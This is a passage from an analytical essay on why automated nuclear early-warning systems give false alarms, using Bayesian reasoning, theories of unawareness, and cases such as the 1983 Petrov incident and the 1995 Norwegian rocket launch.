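Circumscription therefore still makes a closed-world assumption, but about the list of obstacles instead of the list of aircraft. McCarthy calls its results conjectures that the stored facts include everything relevant. In a puzzle, convention makes this conjecture safe, but a person who met six travellers beside a real river would treat it as a hypothesis. He suggests that a cautious program could look for further facts before carrying out its plan, but a response system can do this only if it has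 time.

### Small worlds

McCarthy argues that people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they think of possibilities like the bridge and the sea monster. They cannot give low probabilities to possibilities they have not thought of, so they exclude them by default.

The American statistician Leonard Savage met a similar difficulty in his theory of rational choice under uncertainty, first published in 1954. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes each decision by listing the possible states of the world and the consequence of every act in each state. In one example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage divides the two states, good egg and rotten egg, into four, one for each combination of answers to the two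 questions.

A list of possible states can cover any question that somebody has thought to ask, but each further yes-or-no question doubles its length. Twenty questions give more than a million states, and forty give more than a trillion. Savage thought that nobody could plan even a picnic this way, let alone a whole life. His theory therefore applies to *small worlds*, simplified situations with few enough possibilities for a person to examine them all beforehand. He could not state criteria for choosing a small world and believed that the choice might have to rest on judgement and experience. Smith likewise held that a model must be partial to be usable.

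Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later economists have forgotten this restriction. He compares them to people who use flat geometry on a round Earth. The angles of a small triangle drawn on the ground add up to almost 180 degrees, so local measurements seem to confirm flat geometry, but the angles of a very large triangle add up to much more. Similarly, a response system with an incomplete model can pass its tests if they stay inside the small world its engineers chose.

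### An improbable cause and an absent one

A possibility with a low probability is very different from one that is missing from the list. Statisticians revise probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives, P(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the revised probability. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses on the list, and dividing by it makes the revised probabilities add up to one.

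Suppose a simplified warning computer considers only missiles and satellites, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. It receives echoes that a missile would produce one time in ten and a satellite one time in ten thousand. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a missile to about 50 percent. The following table, also with invented numbers, shows the result if the engineers had included the Moon with a probability of only one in a thousand.

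| Source | Probability beforehand | Probability of these echoes from this source | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Satellite | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Moon | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

A low starting probability for the Moon did little harm, because the evidence raised it. A starting probability of exactly zero would have stayed at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that number. If the engineers had left the Moon off the list, there would have been no number to multiply. The computer would have divided all the probability among the remaining sources, and more echoes of the same kind would have raised the probability it assigned to a missile.

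If the model leaves out the Moon, the denominator is about 0.0002, which means that under the model such echoes should occur on only 1 in 5,000 occasions. A figure this low might prompt engineers to look for a missing cause. But the same echoes from a real missile would give the same figure, and a serious attack is bound to be surprising.

In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) distinguishes a lack of information, where someone doesn't know which event has occurred, from a lack of conception, where they may never have thought of the event.

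Being unaware of an event and being certain that it won't happen can lead to different choices. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2009) shows this with the purchase of a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit under contract 1, and the seller bears it under contract 2. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3 because she expects to pay extra. A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit and overlooks the clauses is indifferent among all three. No assignment of probabilities explains her indifference, because it would require both the lawsuit and its absence to have a probability of zero.

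### Why a complete list leaves no room for unawareness

Dekel and colleagues proved that the standard way of modelling knowledge cannot represent a person who is unaware of some things and aware of others. The standard model begins with a set Ω of all possible states of the world. An event X is a set of states, Know(X) is the set of states in which a person knows that X has occurred, and Unaware(X) is the set in which she is unaware of it. The proof uses four conditions, in which ¬ means "not", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∅ is the empty set:

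- Unaware(X) ⊆ ¬Know(X) ∩ ¬Know(¬Know(X)). A person who is unaware of X doesn't know X, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- Know(Unaware(X)) = ∅. She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- Unaware(X) ⊆ Unaware(Unaware(X)). If she is unaware of X, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Know(Ω) = Ω. She always knows that one of the listed states is the true one.

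Suppose she is unaware of X. By the condition on being unaware of one's unawareness, she is also unaware of the event Unaware(X). The condition on not knowing then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know Unaware(X). But nobody ever knows Unaware(X), so "she doesn't know Unaware(X)" is true in every state, which makes it the same event as Ω. So she doesn't know Ω, which contradicts the requirement that she always knows it. Therefore, she can't be unaware of anything.

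Dekel and colleagues also tried replacing the requirement that a person always knows Ω, the full list of states, with a weaker one, that anyone who is aware of X knows obvious truths about it, such as "X implies X". Even then, a person who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. They trace the problem to using the same list of states for both the analyst's and the person's description of how the world might be. Someone who is unaware of a possibility should have a shorter list than the analyst.

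Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, disputes the conclusion. He argues that anyone who is unaware of something must violate the requirement about Ω, so the requirement cannot be used to refute the standard model, and he proposes a revised one that leaves room for unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had constructed an example of partial unawareness by dropping the requirement, but they rejected it because the person in it failed to recognise obvious truths about things she was aware of. The two sides disagree over which replacement is reasonable, and neither offers a way for a system to assign a probability to something it cannot express.

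Another solution is to use several lists. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) order sets of states by the richness of their vocabulary. For Thule, the richer set might have four states, covering whether a missile is coming and whether the Moon is in the beam. The poorer set has only two, "missile" and "no missile". Deleting the part about the Moon from a state in the richer set gives the corresponding state in the poorer set. In the poorer set, "the Moon is in the beam" is neither true nor false, because the vocabulary cannot express it. An engineer with the richer vocabulary can represent exactly what the computer is unaware of, which the computer cannot do with the poorer one.

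Once someone has discovered the missing possibility, it can be added to the computer's list. Under a proposal that economists call reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratio between the probabilities of missiles and satellites stays the same. The proposal does not determine how much probability the Moon should receive. Binmore doubts that even the ratios should necessarily stay the same, because a person who encounters an event whose implications she had not worked out may sensibly change her mind about which of two other events is more likely.

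### Whether complex systems can be modelled at all

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith (not Brian Cantwell Smith) make the stronger claim, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that a machine needs a mathematical model of a system to reproduce its behaviour, that nobody can construct a complete model of a complex system, and that most natural systems, including the brain, are complex. One of their examples is a single-celled organism called an archaeon, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. Another is the right length for a pause in conversation, which may depend on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, and on whether one of them has just looked at his phone. Fjelland (2024) summarises their argument and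 endorses most of it in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*.

An automated response system needs predictions that are accurate enough for one decision, not a complete model of anything. The BMEWS computer could estimate a missile's point of impact without a model of the Soviet government or of the weather at the target. Landgrebe and Smith allow for this by accepting that mathematics can describe some parts and aspects of complex systems, and Fjelland adds that mathematical models have been most successful in the design of machines. This also weakens their argument about general intelligence, because a machine may match an ability without a model of the system that has it. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters without modeling their brains.

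But a prediction is adequate only as long as the omitted facts would not change it. An excellent estimate of a missile's impact point is meaningless if the object is actually the Moon. The case against automated response systems therefore doesn't require a claim about complexity as strong as Landgrebe and Smith's, since even a simple system with an accurate model can fail because of one omitted fact, as in the example of the late airliner. Another possible answer to the problem of selection is to train a model on data, so that engineers don't have to choose every property by hand.

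### A category for everything else

Engineers who know their list is incomplete can add a catch-all category, "something else". McCarthy's rule already has one, the unnamed "something" that may prevent identification. He insists that a reasoning program needs such an entity, and challenges anyone who disagrees to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without it. The category is also compatible with the theory of unawareness, since Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may know there is something she is unaware of, although she cannot know what it is.

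In a warning system, a catch-all hypothesis reserves some probability for causes that nobody has listed. When radar echoes fit neither missiles nor satellites well, the computer can report the cause as unknown, and its operators can look for more evidence.

Suppose the engineers replace the Moon in the table with "something else" and keep its starting probability of one in a thousand. They must also decide how likely these echoes would be if something else caused them. If they choose 0.9, the probability of "something else" rises to 82 percent, and the probability of a missile is 9 percent. If they choose 0.001, those probabilities are half a percent and about 50 percent. An engineer can calculate or measure how often a satellite produces a given echo, but cannot do the same for "something else" because it covers causes that nobody has described. If the engineers set the number too high,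 the system could attribute a real attack to an unknown cause, especially if the attacker had made it look unusual.

The starting probability is easier to estimate where alarms are frequent. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next alarm will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of alarms. If investigators have traced 500 false alarms from a car's emergency brake, and 10 had causes that appeared only once, that chance is about 10 in 500, or 2 percent. The estimate assumes that the next alarm will arise in the same conditions as the earlier ones. A carmaker can collect hundreds of false alarms in ordinary traffic, but a missile warning system produces far fewer, almost all in peacetime.

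## How context changes what an alarm means

An officer who receives a missile alarm needs to know how likely it is that missiles are really coming. That depends partly on how reliable the sensors are and partly on facts they can't detect, such as how often anyone attacks and what is happening in the world that day. An alarm from the same equipment can therefore be almost certainly false one week and worth taking seriously the next.

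### The chance that an alarm is true

The calculation uses yearly rates. The base rate, a, is the number of real attacks per year. The detection rate, d, is the share of those attacks that set off an alarm, and f is the number of false alarms per year. In an average year the system gives ad true alarms and f false ones, so

chance that an alarm is true = ad / (ad + f)

This is Bayes' rule with rates in place of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes once in 1,000 years, and that the system detects every attack but also gives two false alarms a year. Over 1,000 years it will give one true alarm and 2,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 2,000 is true.

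Better detection does little to raise the chance that an alarm is true, because d, the probability of detecting a real threat, can't exceed 1. Raising d from 0.9 to 1 increases that chance by only about a ninth. Cutting false alarms from two a year to one every ten years makes it about 20 times higher.

Nobody knows the base rate of nuclear attacks, but history puts a rough upper limit on it. The United States has operated missile warning radars since 1960 and has not been attacked. If the rate has been constant, 66 years without an attack rule out a rate above about one every 22 years, with 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, if a system gave two false alarms a year, only about one in 45 of its alarms would be real.

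Further evidence changes the odds. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

In the illustration, the odds of a real attack after an alarm are 1 to 2,000. If a crisis makes attacks a hundred times more frequent, one every ten years, the odds rise to 1 to 20, and the alarm has about a 5 percent chance of being true. If the officer then notices something that is fifty times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack (a likelihood ratio of 1/50), the odds fall to 1 to 1,000, a chance of about 0.1 percent.

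Officers had evidence of this kind on 3 June 1980, when the failed NORAD chip caused the first of its false alarms. Borning writes that the displays at SAC headquarters showed submarine-launched missiles, cleared, and then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's displays showed something different, and NORAD had no sign of an attack. Real missiles would have produced a more coherent picture. The officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

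The 5 percent figure holds only if the crisis leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, which is unlikely. In a crisis, more aircraft are in the air, forces hold more exercises, and observers report things they would normally ignore. If false alarms became ten times more frequent while attacks became a hundred times more frequent, an alarm would have only a 0.5 percent chance of being true. An officer who considers the greater danger of attack but not the increase in false alarms will believe alarms too readily.

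### A stated certainty of 99.9 percent

A warning computer can report a probability along with its alarm, such as the 99.9 percent in Borning's unconfirmed version of the Thule alarm. An officer can't infer from this that only one such report in a thousand is wrong unless the system's world model covers the situation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined the same problem in scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is really the probability on condition that the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

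P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed rate of flaws may be too low. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a seriously flawed paper can go unretracted.

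*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far greater.

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory (T), the adequacy of its model (M) and the correctness of its calculations (C):

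P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as its purpose requires. According to most accounts, the model was the only inadequate part of the system at Thule.

One objection is that doubts about an argument could lower the probability of a catastrophe as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. They add that when an estimate is extremely high, almost any alternative is lower, so doubts about a warning computer's model should lower a reported certainty of 99.9 percent.

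The size of the reduction depends on P(A), the probability that the model covers the situation. The officer needs this probability given that the computer has just reported an attack, which is different from the share of days on which the model works. That share may be very close to 1. The following table, with invented numbers, assumes one attack in 1,000 years and one report in ten years from a cause that the model omits.

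| Cause of a report with 99.9 percent certainty | Reports in a million years |
|---|---|
| Real attack | 1,000 |
| Error that the model allows for | 1 |
| Cause outside the model | 100,000 |

Only about 1 percent of these reports are true. The officer had little reason to think the model was failing before the report arrived, but afterwards the probability that it has failed is about 99 percent. The alarm is evidence of a failure because omitted causes produce such alarms much more often than attacks do. Ord and colleagues make the same point about a catastrophe with a calculated probability of one in a billion. If it happens, a flaw in the calculation is a much better explanation than bad luck.

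The 99.9 percent figure is roughly right only if causes missing from the model produce such reports no more than about once in a million years. No warning system has operated long enough to establish that.

Officers still can't ignore the alarm. If attacks happen once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that one begins in any given ten minutes is about one in 50 million, so a 1 percent chance is about 500,000 times higher. That increase justifies an urgent search for more evidence. Whether it also justifies a response depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

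### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system, called Oko ("eye"), could detect American missiles by the infrared light from their exhaust. Ground radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide. The satellites could extend that to about 30.

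An alarm sounded and the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was valid and inform his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause from the positions of the satellite and the Sun. Nine satellites on long, narrow orbits monitored the American missile fields in turn. The one monitoring them at the time, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there, the United States appeared at the edge of the Earth. Soviet engineers had chosen this grazing view because the long path through the air absorbed much of the infrared light from sunlit ground before it reached the sensors.

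High clouds would have made this design fail, since there is little air above them to absorb the sunlight they reflect. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but at a grazing angle they can reflect it like mirrors. When the alarm sounded, a few days after the autumn equinox, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were in a straight line. Forden and colleagues suggest that one patch of cloud after another reflected sunlight into the sensors, and that the computer classified each one as a launch.

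They call this a guess, and they had no direct evidence of clouds over Malmstrom. But it explains the time of the alarm, and it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision in 1984 to start keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic to see the missile fields from a second angle. Sunlight could not reflect into both satellites at once.

According to Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the warning. This does not fit as well with the reflection explanation, because a reflection that depends on an exact alignment should not appear to satellites in other positions. Petrov's interviews are the main source for what happened in the bunker, and nobody outside the Soviet leadership heard of the incident until the 1990s, so he may not have remembered the order of events exactly.

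### Petrov's reasons as likelihood ratios

Petrov knew the system's weaknesses unusually well. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time improving Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Chatham House reports that he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

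He gave several reasons for his decision, and each can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. The table starts from odds of 1 to 20, as in the illustrative crisis above. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how much each reason might count.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from a mature system during a crisis | – | 1 to 20 |
| The system is new and gives ten false alarms a year instead of two | 1/5 | 1 to 100 |
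| It reports only five missiles | 1/25 | 1 to 2,500 |
| Ground radars see nothing in the first minutes | 1 | 1 to 2,500 |
| Ground radars still see nothing when warheads should be in view | 1/100 | 1 to 250,000 |

An alarm from a new system is weaker evidence of an attack, because the system may be unreliable and produce more false alarms.

The small number of missiles is stronger evidence. Petrov reasoned that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles. The ratio of 1/25 comes from assuming that 2 percent of real attacks and half of all false alarms would appear as so few launches. Oko's model could represent the number of missiles but not the American strategy that made the number suspicious.

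The lack of radar confirmation is harder to assess. According to Physics Today, the ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they would have detected missiles only some minutes later. Until then, they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a detection had a likelihood ratio of 1. It became strong evidence against an attack only once warheads should have been detectable. If Petrov counted it as evidence when he first reported a false alarm, he gave it too much weight.

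Petrov was also suspicious because the system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. According to Chatham House, he believed the system could not technically reach that rating under the conditions that night. If he was right, a fault was more likely than a genuine attack to produce the rating, so the high rating was a reason to doubt the warning.

Petrov later said he had put the odds at 50/50, which is very far from the odds in the table. To reach even odds after accounting for the new system and the small number of missiles, he would have had to start at 125 to 1 in favour of an attack. He may have been describing how uncertain he felt when the alarm sounded, or he may have thought his reasons were much weaker than the ratios in the table imply. Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both in an attack and in a false alarm.

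### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous", and popular accounts often credit Petrov with saving the world. Podvig, one of the three authors and a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has since assessed it more calmly. He accepts Petrov's account and praises his judgement, but notes that Petrov had at least three levels of command above him: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false.

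Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not practise launch on warning. Its forces planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, and in the 1980s they were preparing to launch while an attack was still in progress. In either case, he says, the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. In response to an alarm, it would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch any missiles.

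This argument is persuasive about the procedure. The higher commands would also have had more evidence than Petrov, because the radars would have had time to detect any warheads while the alarm passed up the chain. But frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure, and even a preliminary command might have done harm. Borning warned that each side could see the other's preparations and respond with its own. After the June 1980 alarms, American officials could not rule out such a chain reaction.

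Accounts also differ on whether the decision to pass on the alarm was Petrov's. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled officers telephoning him for more information. In that case, his report affected how his superiors interpreted an alarm they already had.

### When context misleads

Petrov's knowledge of American strategy helped him, but the politics of that autumn could easily have misled him. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft in the area, and when its path crossed the airliner's, they followed the airliner by mistake. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which should have made a spy plane seem less likely, but the controllers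 on the ground did not react. They knew a spy plane had been there that night, and this accurate context made the wrong identification more convincing.

The Soviet leadership had also been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, in an intelligence programme called Operation RYaN. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, KGB officers abroad were instructed in February 1983 to report on matters such as evacuation plans for government leaders, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Many of these would have been very poor indicators. A blood bank may fill up after a donation campaign, so a full one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. According to Chatham House, the officers' reports were often inflated and led Moscow to ask for more, so Moscow's fear helped to produce the reports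 that seemed to justify it.

Several weak reports can look like strong evidence when people combine them. Borning gives an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, British and French forces were invading Egypt, and Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. The American military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports together might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

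In Bracken's account, every report was wrong or had an innocent explanation. The reported jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

Suppose each of the four reports was three times as likely if the Soviet Union was preparing an attack as if it was not. If the reports were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, enough to raise odds of 1:1,000 to about 1:12. But if the tension led observers to report ambiguous things, each report would have been almost as likely without an attack. With a ratio of 1.1 for each, the combined ratio would be only about 1.5. Headquarters also receives many reports on such a night, and people may remember the four that fit together and forget the rest.

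Later research has complicated Bracken's account. In *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, the historian Maloney (2026) found from newly declassified records that the aircraft, a Canberra reconnaissance jet, was shot down. ACIG, an aviation history site, credits Syrian pilots in Meteor jets. British sources at the time blamed MiGs flown by Soviet or Czech instructors, partly because they assumed no Arab pilot could have shot down a British aircraft. Ruling out Syrian pilots made Soviet involvement seem much more probable than it was.

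Sources also disagree on how to explain the MiGs. TIME reported that the alarm faded within hours, when intelligence officers concluded that Egypt's President Nasser had sent his Russian-built planes to Damascus for safety. Flight Journal writes that the US embassy in Damascus had reported more than 100 MiGs parked in the desert, and that Britain flew secret missions over Syria to check. If the lost Canberra was on one of those missions, the report of the MiGs led to the report that the Canberra was shot down, and nobody should have counted the two as independent evidence.

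Maloney also shows that the Soviet threat that month was real. On 5 November, Soviet ambassadors delivered letters that hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Eisenhower's military chiefs recommended thirteen measures to improve readiness, and he approved all of them except moving SAC's tanker aircraft forward. On 19 and 20 November, more than 20 Soviet bombers flew deep into the Arctic, the first time American analysts had known them to operate there in large numbers. The base rate of attack may well have been higher than usual, even though the four reports were weak evidence that an attack had begun.

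Even correct reports were easy to misread in these conditions. In September 1956, American intelligence learned that the entire Soviet military had cancelled leave. Because they were already preoccupied with Suez, CIA analysts took this as a signal to Britain and France. Maloney notes that they seem not to have connected it with Poland, where Soviet control was weakening.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

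Sometimes decisive context is sent but doesn't reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than earlier Norwegian rockets. Operators at the Olenegorsk radar in the Russian Arctic detected it, and on their equipment it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. A general in the Russian warning system, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, said that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight.

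The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December 1994. According to Chatham House, the letter gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. Accounts differ on what happened to it. In one, the Russian foreign ministry failed to forward it to the military, and in another it was lost in the post.

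The letter could have made the launch weaker evidence of an attack. For a rough estimate, suppose the radar operators normally expected a large rocket from that area on one day in 1,000 without an attack. The letter announced a launch at some time within 27 days, which made a harmless launch on any one of those days about 37 times more likely.

A very suspicious analyst might not have accepted this, since an attacker could use an announced launch as cover for another. The KGB's 1983 instructions had warned of an attack disguised as manoeuvres or training. But the letter also gave the expected impact areas, which the operators could have compared with the rocket's course.

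The rocket was alone, and Russian officers had studied the possibility that an attack would start with a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would blind their radars before the main strike. Under that theory, they should expect to see one missile near the northern coast. A rule that ignored small numbers of missiles would have helped Petrov when his system reported five in 1983, but by this reasoning it could have made officers miss the start of a real attack. The likelihood ratio of a small number depends on how the officer believes an enemy would attack.

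Assessments of the danger vary widely, and Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects many of them. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age because the Russian president had opened his nuclear briefcase in response to a perceived threat. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) extended the real events into an imaginary minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe", as part of its case against keeping nuclear missiles constantly ready to launch.

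Podvig rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He thinks the alarm probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but doubts it reached Yeltsin that day, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. He believes the Russian system would not launch anything in response to one missile. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, disagrees about the briefcase and believes the system activated it automatically. But he says officials assessed the situation within minutes, and that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews.

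Many of these people had reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. Yeltsin's army was struggling in Chechnya, and the Moscow newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear strength. Officers in the warning system were trying to keep the missile forces from taking it over, so a dramatic success was useful to them. Western advocates of lower alert levels benefited from a frightening example, while Russian officials had an interest in presenting their system as safe. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms control expert, said in Frontline's *Alexander Pikayev* that the incident had shown the system's efficiency. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Russia never officially disclosed the details.

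The calmer accounts are more convincing about how the alarm ended, because even several of the more alarming accounts agree that the Russians saw within minutes that the rocket was heading away from their territory. How far the alarm travelled before then is uncertain. Relations between Russia and the United States were fairly good, which made an attack less likely, so the incident does not show how the same officers would have reacted in a year like 1983.

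Four years later, Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Norway had again given notice and that Russian missile forces calmly confirmed the rocket posed no threat. Russia and the United States have had centres for exchanging launch notices since the late 1980s, but Chatham House notes that Russia and Norway still have no equivalent.

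## Independent confirmation and failures with a common cause

Norway's letter could have explained the 1995 alarm, but advance notice isn't guaranteed. The usual safeguard is a second sensor. Agreement between two sensors is strong evidence of a threat only if they rarely give false alarms at the same time.

### Why two sources fail together

Suppose each of two channels gives a false alarm once in 1,000 trials. If their errors are independent, a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely, and both are wrong together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, trials. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that always affects both, such as a fault in a shared power supply. If p is each channel's error rate and β is the share of its errors that have a common cause, the chance of a joint error is

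βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so the channels are wrong together about once in 10,000 trials. This is about a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Adding a third channel exposed to the same cause would barely reduce this rate.

A second alarm should count for much less when a common cause can make both channels fail. Using the same numbers, suppose the second channel detects every real attack. If it is independent, it wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises the odds of a real attack from 1:2,000 to 1:2. With the common cause, it wrongly confirms about one false alarm in ten, so the ratio is only about 10 and the odds rise to about 1:200.

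Channels can fail together without sharing any equipment. Suppose each channel works perfectly except during magnetic storms, which occupy 1 percent of the time, when it has a one in ten chance of a false alarm. Each channel's overall error rate is still one in 1,000, but both are wrong together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of trials, which is again one in 10,000.

Designers who work separately can also make the same omissions. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

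### Heat from the engine and echoes from the missile

The American missile warning system uses dual phenomenology to avoid shared errors. Under this rule, two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack by detecting different physical effects. Satellites detect the infrared light of a burning missile engine, and minutes later radars on the ground detect echoes from the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes this process. The two senators investigated the alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

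Few harmless things look like a missile to both radar and the satellite sensors that detect launches. The Moon returns radar echoes but does not look like an engine igniting in a Soviet missile field. Sunlit clouds probably caused the Soviet alarm of 1983, but they would not have produced a missile's track on radar.

The order in which sensors report is also evidence. On 21 June 1978, a computer error at PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, led to an emergency conference call. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning. PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence, and real missiles should have set off the earlier ones first.

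Dual phenomenology cannot correct an omission that both kinds of sensor share. A heat signature and a radar echo together show that a rocket is flying, but not whether anyone intends an attack. The Norwegian research rocket had a hot exhaust and a solid body, so a satellite and a radar could both have confirmed that it was flying.

In a similar case, on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes into the conference call, officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, but the officers needed a better prediction of where the missiles would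 land.

The rule also has no effect on faults that arise after the data from the two kinds of sensor are combined. NORAD's computers analysed reports from all the sensors and sent the results to three other command posts: SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. A fault in those computers or in the outgoing messages could produce a warning of an attack that no sensor had detected. As a check, the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar, Pave Paws, also sent their data directly to all four posts, but BMEWS and the remaining radars reported only to NORAD.

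Officers had to judge ambiguous signals every day, in conference calls at three levels: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. According to Hart and Goldwater, there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, about 4 percent of the total, dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders, and none led to a missile attack conference, which includes the President.

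### Simulated missiles on a live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Press reports, and later Borning, blamed the false alarm on someone who had loaded a test tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers was simulating an attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. The U.S. Space Force's *721st msg* adds that the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system.

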